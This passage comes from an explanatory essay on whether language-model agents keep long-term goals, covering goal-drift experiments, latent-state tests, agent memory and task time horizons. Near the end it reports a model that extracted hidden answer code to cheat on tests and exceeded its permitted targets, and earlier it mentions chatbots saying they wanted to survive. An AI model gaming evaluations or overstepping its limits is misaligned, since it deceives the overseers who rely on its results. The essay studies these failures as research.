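It also assumes that the agent sees the full environment state, which a language model deployed in the world never does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows agents that choose at random. For these agents, δ has to be below ½, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and we can infer nothing from its choices.

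The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent because, as Cifuentes explains, the goals are about hidden states and have no deadline. After its first step, the agent can move at random and will eventually pull the lever often enough. It needs to know how often the gate opens only to choose its first step, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. A penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. If the goals were about observations instead, an agent that always sees the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

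So even in this setting, success requires knowledge of how the world works but not of where the agent is in it. Weights can contain the first kind of knowledge. A language model with a deadline also needs the second kind, which it must get from what it can currently observe or from its transcript and notes.

### Which thing would have the goal?

If something in such a system has a long-term goal, it is not obvious what that thing is. As with the thermostat, the answer depends partly on where we draw the boundary. Philosophers have proposed several candidates:

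| Candidate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The model, as defined by its weights | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| A computer that runs the model | One conversation can use several computers, and one computer can run many conversations |
| The model in a single conversation | A prompt can change its character halfway through |
| A conversation, even if the model changes | The new model replaces the internal states of the old one |
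| A persona, meaning a stable character that the model adopts | Many of the characters a model can play may not be stable enough to count |
| The model together with its files | Several agents can share the same files |

The philosopher David Chalmers favours the conversation, rather than the model or the computer, as the thing we talk to. In the announcement of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, he describes it as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, tied to a "memory thread". He uses the prefix to leave open whether these are real mental states. He rejects the model partly because it doesn't change during a conversation, and the computer because successive steps may run in New York, Texas and California. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account is mostly about mechanics and neglects what the interaction is like. But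 the mechanics matter for goals, because they determine what can carry over from one step to the next.

Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, as Beckmann and Butlin summarise it, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Goldstein and Lederman think the model as a whole fails this test. The approach suits the behavioural sense of wanting, and it allows the answer to vary with the goal. If "wants the plant to flower" predicts behaviour in only one conversation, the goal belongs to that conversation.

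Beckmann and Butlin accept much of Chalmers's reasoning but think that a change of model brings a new mind, because the new model can't use the old one's keys and values. They also reply to Jonathan Birch, who argues that successive runs of a model have too little in common for anything to persist through a conversation. The plan for "rabbit" is good evidence against Birch, since it connects one run to the next. But attention works only within a conversation, so a goal that spans Monday's conversation and Tuesday's has to come from the weights, the world or some stored text.

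If a long-term goal comes from the model's weights, a thousand separate conversations could share it. Suppose the model looks after a thousand plants, one in each conversation. In each conversation, it might aim only for flowers on that conversation's plant, which would be a thousand similar goals. Or it might aim in every conversation for as many flowers in the world as possible, and might then give up one plant's water to save three others. In the second case, it makes sense to say the model has a single goal, even though no information passes between the conversations.

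However, a model's weights alone may not determine what it prefers. Beckmann and Butlin report that researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much it likes a task. Activity along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email when the model acted as its usual helpful assistant, but high for the phishing email when it took on an "evil" persona. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add personas to the list, whether a persona is counted within one conversation or across all the conversations in which a model adopts the same character. A persona that keeps returning could have a long-term goal even if the model sometimes plays other characters who don't share it.

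Files are the best candidate for holding goals that begin after training. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that when a language agent stores sentences in a memory, the presence of a sentence there "plays a direct causal role" in what the agent does. If the owner changes "she wants tulips" to "she wants roses" in the file, the agent buys different bulbs. Perrier and Bennett would object that the file is only more context for a model that never changes. But the plant robot's counter was also only an input to a fixed rule, and the robot could not have kept to its schedule without it. Other people can easily change the goal by editing the file, but that doesn't make the goal unreal.

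A goal can come from the model's weights or from its saved files, and one can also change without the other. Suppose the developers replace the model in March, and the owner keeps the files. The promise about the cat survives if the new model reads the note and acts on it. If the aim of having spring flowers came only from the old weights, and nobody wrote it down, the new model may let the buds dry out.

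## How well language model agents keep their goals in practice

A language model agent usually gets its goal from its system prompt, a set of instructions at the start of the transcript. The same transcript then records everything that happens later, including messages from other people, tool results and the agent's own actions. The goal is therefore one part of the agent's growing state, and other parts may favour a different goal.

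### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund. Each step represented a quarter of a year, in which the agent received news and share prices and then bought or sold shares. Its system prompt told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Shares that served one goal worked against the other.

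The researchers then pressured the agent to pursue the other goal. Stakeholders sent emails complaining about the fund's direction, news articles praised its competitors, and colleagues asked distracting technical questions. If the agent gave in, it read articles approving of its new strategy. No message contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

The drift score measures how much the proportion of its budget that an agent spends on the right stocks falls under pressure. If the agent spends 80 per cent on them without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2. The maximum is 1.

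All four models in the study, all from 2024, drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. With profit as the goal, their scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. With low emissions as the goal, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A more forceful prompt, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions, removed nearly all the drift. So some of the drift may have come from a vague instruction, since a fund manager whose clients complain about pollution could reasonably conclude that they want something besides profit.

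In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit first as a means to cutting emissions later, then notice when the fund had reached a target and switch. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, and even in the hardest conditions it kept only a little money in shares it should have sold. When the researchers asked the agents to state their goal at the end of the hardest version, GPT-4o mini usually named something close to the competing goal, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

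### Why the agents drifted

How far back the instruction was in the text explains little of the drift by itself. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, the agents mostly drifted much less than they had after a real profit phase.

Another explanation is that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour. To test this, the researchers kept the messages the agent received during the profit phase but replaced everything it did with meaningless strings. Agents drifted more when the transcript contained more of these strings, and the models that drifted most in the original experiment tended to drift most here too. This fits the idea that agents match patterns in their context more as it grows. But most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.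 An agent that copies meaningless strings also makes no trades, which counts as maximum drift, so a high score in this test means only that the agent stopped pursuing its goal, and it may not have adopted another.

The researchers also swapped transcripts between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a profit phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made some wrong purchases when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini, though it had made none when continuing its own. Most of these differences were not significant either.

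If copying is the main cause, keeping an instruction in the context window doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. After a long profit phase, the transcript contains one instruction to cut emissions and dozens of examples of buying for profit. The agent has lost no information, but its policy may give the examples more weight than the instruction.

### Drift inherited from another agent

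Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the fund simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used an especially explicit prompt and a slightly different score, which equals the fraction of the budget in the wrong shares when the agent has invested all of it. All the newer models stayed at or near zero over 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit.

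Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually kept drifting. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that write out their reasoning before acting did better, usually identifying the right goal but having trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps.

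Recovery was harder when GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 steps on a temporary goal. Only GPT-5.1 then consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the other models put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the old ones.

A model that takes over in this way inherits GPT-4o mini's shares as well as its transcript. Its score can therefore stay high until it sells those shares, even if it has adopted the right goal. Some models may have kept the shares because the prompt did not make clear that they should sell them. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly included existing shares in the budget.

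Even so, the experiment shows a weakness of keeping a goal in a transcript. The new model has no separate memory to check the transcript against, so GPT-4o mini's trades become part of its agent state just as its own trades would. A simple remedy is to delete the transcript and give the model only its instructions and the current portfolio, but this would also remove any useful commitments the first agent had made.

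An agent's own past can have the same effect. In another test, the models pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched. A model that reads the whole transcript afresh sees an agent that seems to have disobeyed its instructions from the start, and it has to decide whether to trust the instructions or the behaviour.

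The results also depend on the task. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to put insured patients first, while patient deaths and pressure from staff pushed it to put the sickest first. After taking over from a drifting GPT-4o mini, every newer model except Qwen3-235B recovered well. They suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a fund. Many people would also prefer the drifting agent here, since it treats the sickest patients first. The drift score measures how closely an agent follows its prompt, so a low score is good only if the prompt's instructions are good.

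### Can a model hold an unspoken choice?

The fund's goal was always written in the transcript. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun et al., 2026) tests in three experiments whether a model can retain information that isn't written down.

In the first, they asked a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After a fixed reply saying it had done so, they asked whether it was thinking of a particular number, using 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers. If the model picks a number and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of answering "yes" must add up to 1, because exactly one number is correct in any conversation.

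For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, so they denied almost every number. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but this was probably a coincidence, because its total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Even a total of exactly 1 wouldn't prove that a model had chosen a number and remembered it. A model whose weights always lead it to accept seven and reject everything else would also have a total of 1, and many of the models did favour seven.

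The second experiment was a guessing game in which the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in every game, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5 per cent of its games without a contradiction. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored choice, but their follow-up suggests this is only part of the problem. When they told GPT-4o what its object was before every question and also gave it the correct rankings of objects by size, weight and so on, it still contradicted itself in 72.5 per cent of games.

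The third experiment used a magic trick in which the model had to think of four numbers, copy and rearrange them in its head over several turns, and set one aside. If the model follows the steps correctly, the last number left equals the one it set aside. Of the 11 models that completed the trick without writing out any reasoning, nine got matching numbers less than 6 per cent of the time.

Models trained to reason in text did far better at the trick. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time and o3-mini 97 per cent of the time, though o4-mini managed only 36 per cent. But they could succeed without having chosen anything earlier, by choosing four numbers in their last reply and writing out each step. Reasoning didn't solve the problem in the number game, where an earlier choice was essential. DeepSeek-R1's total was 0.64 and o4-mini's was 0.03.

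### Later models and hidden reasoning

Whether hidden reasoning helps depends on whether the system keeps it. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had models choose a secret word for a game of hangman, or play a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, they made copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model for its secret, and in the others they asked whether the secret was some other word or illness that fitted the answers so far. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had named and rejected all the others. The table gives the range of pass rates for four models, with 50 runs each:

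| What the model kept between turns | Hangman | Secret illness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the visible conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and one of four systems for looking up past messages | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| The conversation and all its hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| The conversation and a short private note, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

A private note of under 100 tokens worked about as well as the full reasoning, which used roughly ten times as much context. The low figures for the secret illness with private memory come from one model, Qwen3-32B, which often revealed the illness. Systems for looking up past messages didn't solve the problem, because they store what has appeared in the conversation and the secret never does.

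Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent with only the public conversation can't answer consistently about a secret while that conversation leaves more than one secret possible. Suppose "cat" and "dog" both fit the conversation so far, and the player guesses the letter C. The right answer depends on the secret, but the agent sees the same text in both cases, so it must give the same answer or choose among answers with the same probabilities. The proof works only if the secret can differ between games that begin identically. A model whose weights always made it choose "cat" could answer consistently without private memory, but anyone who had played before would know the word.

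ChatGPT Voice still had this problem in November 2026. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) describes five games in which the assistant had to think of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, it had to say how many digits were right and in the right place, and how many were right but in the wrong place. It contradicted itself in all five games, between the fourth and seventh guesses. In one game, its first six answers were consistent only with 73685, but when the program guessed that number, the assistant replied that just two digits were in the right place. At the end of four games, it named a number that contradicted most of its answers, and at the end of the other, it said it had forgotten.

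This was a small test of one voice product with its long-term memory feature switched on, so it doesn't show that every current system would fail. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default, and OpenAI lets developers pass reasoning from one turn to the next. A model could store a number in that reasoning, but only if it wrote the number down. OpenAI hasn't documented whether ChatGPT Voice keeps its reasoning.

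A model could also behave perfectly without a secret number. At each turn, it could pick at random a number that fits all its earlier answers and answer as if it were the secret. In simulations, guessers needed an average of 5.92 guesses against this kind of host, exactly as many as against one that had chosen a number. The two hosts are equally committed in the behavioural sense, but only one has an inner state that represents a number. But the host without one must take its whole history into account at every turn. A simulated host that did this on 95 per cent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 per cent of games.

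These results are consistent with the finding that Claude planned to end a line with "rabbit" before writing the line. A model can work out that plan again from the text, but it can't recover a random choice that isn't in the text.

### Models that edit their own context

In an ordinary agent, the transcript grows until it fills the context window or a program written by someone else shortens it. In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models, which they call StateLMs, to manage the transcript themselves. A StateLM can search a long document, read a passage, write the important points in a notebook, and delete the passage from its context. Some of the agent's actions therefore determine what f keeps and discards in the rule z′ = f(z, a, o).

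The researchers started with Qwen3 models and trained them on examples from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. They kept only examples that ended in a correct answer and in which the model had deleted text promptly. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 for an answer that was unfinished or in the wrong format. The table compares the largest StateLM with the Qwen3 model it came from:

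| Task | Average input in tokens | Qwen3-14B | StateLM-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about novels | 119,000 | 78% | 85% |
| Questions about past chats | 115,000 | 54% | 64% |
| Research questions | 552,000 | 5% | 53% |

On the first two tasks, StateLM did better with a context window a quarter of the size. The gap on research questions is wide partly because the material doesn't fit in the ordinary model's window, whereas StateLM can search it. Training mattered for models of this size. On the document questions, Qwen3-14B with the same tools and detailed instructions, but no special training, got at most 30 per cent right, often because its context overflowed. A much larger Qwen3 model did about as well as StateLM on the research questions with the tools alone.

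These tests measure correct answers and don't directly measure whether a model keeps its goal. StateLM can delete its own past actions and the results of its tools, but the original question stays in its context. If the model deletes text containing a decision it made along the way, the decision survives only if the model wrote it down first. Models don't always do this well without training. In the hangman experiments, models that decided for themselves when to rewrite their private note passed 12 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 100 per cent when a program made them update it every turn.

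### When new beliefs change what a goal means

Lasting memory may also change an agent's goals. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, an essay from April 2025, Seth Herd argues as follows:

1. Agents that remember what they learn are more useful, so developers will build them. An office worker who could form no new memories would need detailed instructions for every task and would never get better at it.
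2. What an agent believes affects how it applies its goals. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian.
3. An agent that forms new beliefs during use may therefore start to behave as if its goals had changed, although nobody has retrained it.

An agent might have the goal of being helpful and honest to people. If it concludes that some animals or AI systems are people, and stores that conclusion, it will apply the same goal very differently. Hibbard's agents have a similar problem, because the description of their goal may come to match a different part of their model as they learn.

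Herd accepts that most new beliefs don't change an agent's goals. If the plant robot learns that its plant is a cactus, it will water less, but it still wants a healthy plant. But there may be no way to block the few beliefs that change what a goal means without also blocking useful facts that developers want agents to learn.

Commenters on the essay also discussed how deep such changes could go. The writer gwern first wondered whether ChatGPT's new memory feature involved some retraining for each user. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali replied that this would be far too inefficient, and gwern came to agree, because ChatGPT either fully recalled a particular fact from an earlier conversation or didn't recall it at all. This suggests that the system looks up stored text. If so, a new belief lasts only while the system retrieves the text, and a user can remove the belief by deleting the text. Herd's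 argument covers stored text as well as retraining, so this doesn't refute it.

The essay's evidence was thin. Herd mentioned chatbots that said they were self-aware and wanted to survive, but admitted not having examined these reports closely. Herd also thought that the agents of early 2025 were not yet competent enough to direct their own memory. Another commenter, plex, called this kind of change one of the main reasons current alignment methods will fail with future systems. Herd was less pessimistic, because those methods still shape the model at the centre of the agent, but found it hard to predict where an agent's values would end up if it kept reflecting on them.

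There is now better evidence that stored text can change what an agent does. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or thrift, then set them tasks where those traits were irrelevant. In all eight models, the memories made the agents choose worse tool settings, at rates of 38 to 83 per cent, compared with 5 to 12 per cent with neutral memories. The researchers refined their 105 scenarios to bring out this failure, so it is probably less common in everyday use. The agents were also misapplying a user's preferences, which is a simpler problem than drawing new conclusions about who counts as a person.

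*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries can gradually distort an agent's stored memories. For example, "Never let the cat near the plant" might become "the owner worries about the cat", and then disappear. An agent may also act on an outdated fact even when the correction is in its context, which *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls state drift. Better retrieval doesn't help in that case, because the agent already has the correction.

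*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in language model agents, presents memory as a remedy for goal drift because it can keep the main goal explicit while the agent works on details. In the same system, a note that restates the owner's goal can make the agent steadier, while a note about something else may pull it away from that goal.

### How long a task can agents complete?

The best-known measure of how long a task agents can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, and the agent may be much faster.

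METR published its latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 models in the drift experiments are far less capable, so their scores are weak evidence of how often today's best agents drift.

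Agents do worse on tasks whose results cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. The estimates on METR's scale, based on models' general benchmark scores, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

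Even if long tasks require steady steering, as Soares argues, a successful run doesn't always show what the agent was steering towards. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating, which it had detected more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An agent that does this keeps working towards a high score, but not towards the result the task's author wanted.

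Agents can also pursue the right result by unauthorised means. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement is large, but it comes from one test by the model's developer. The test measures whether an agent respects a limit on its goal, which is a different skill from continuing to pursue the goal under pressure.

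Even a week-long task usually has one goal, which someone supplies at the start, and the run ends when the agent finishes. *Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes this from persistent operation, in which some of the agent's state carries over from one task to the next and affects what it does later. Someone who wants an agent to look after a plant for several years needs persistent operation, and can't tell from a time horizon of a week whether the agent will remember in April what it promised in October.
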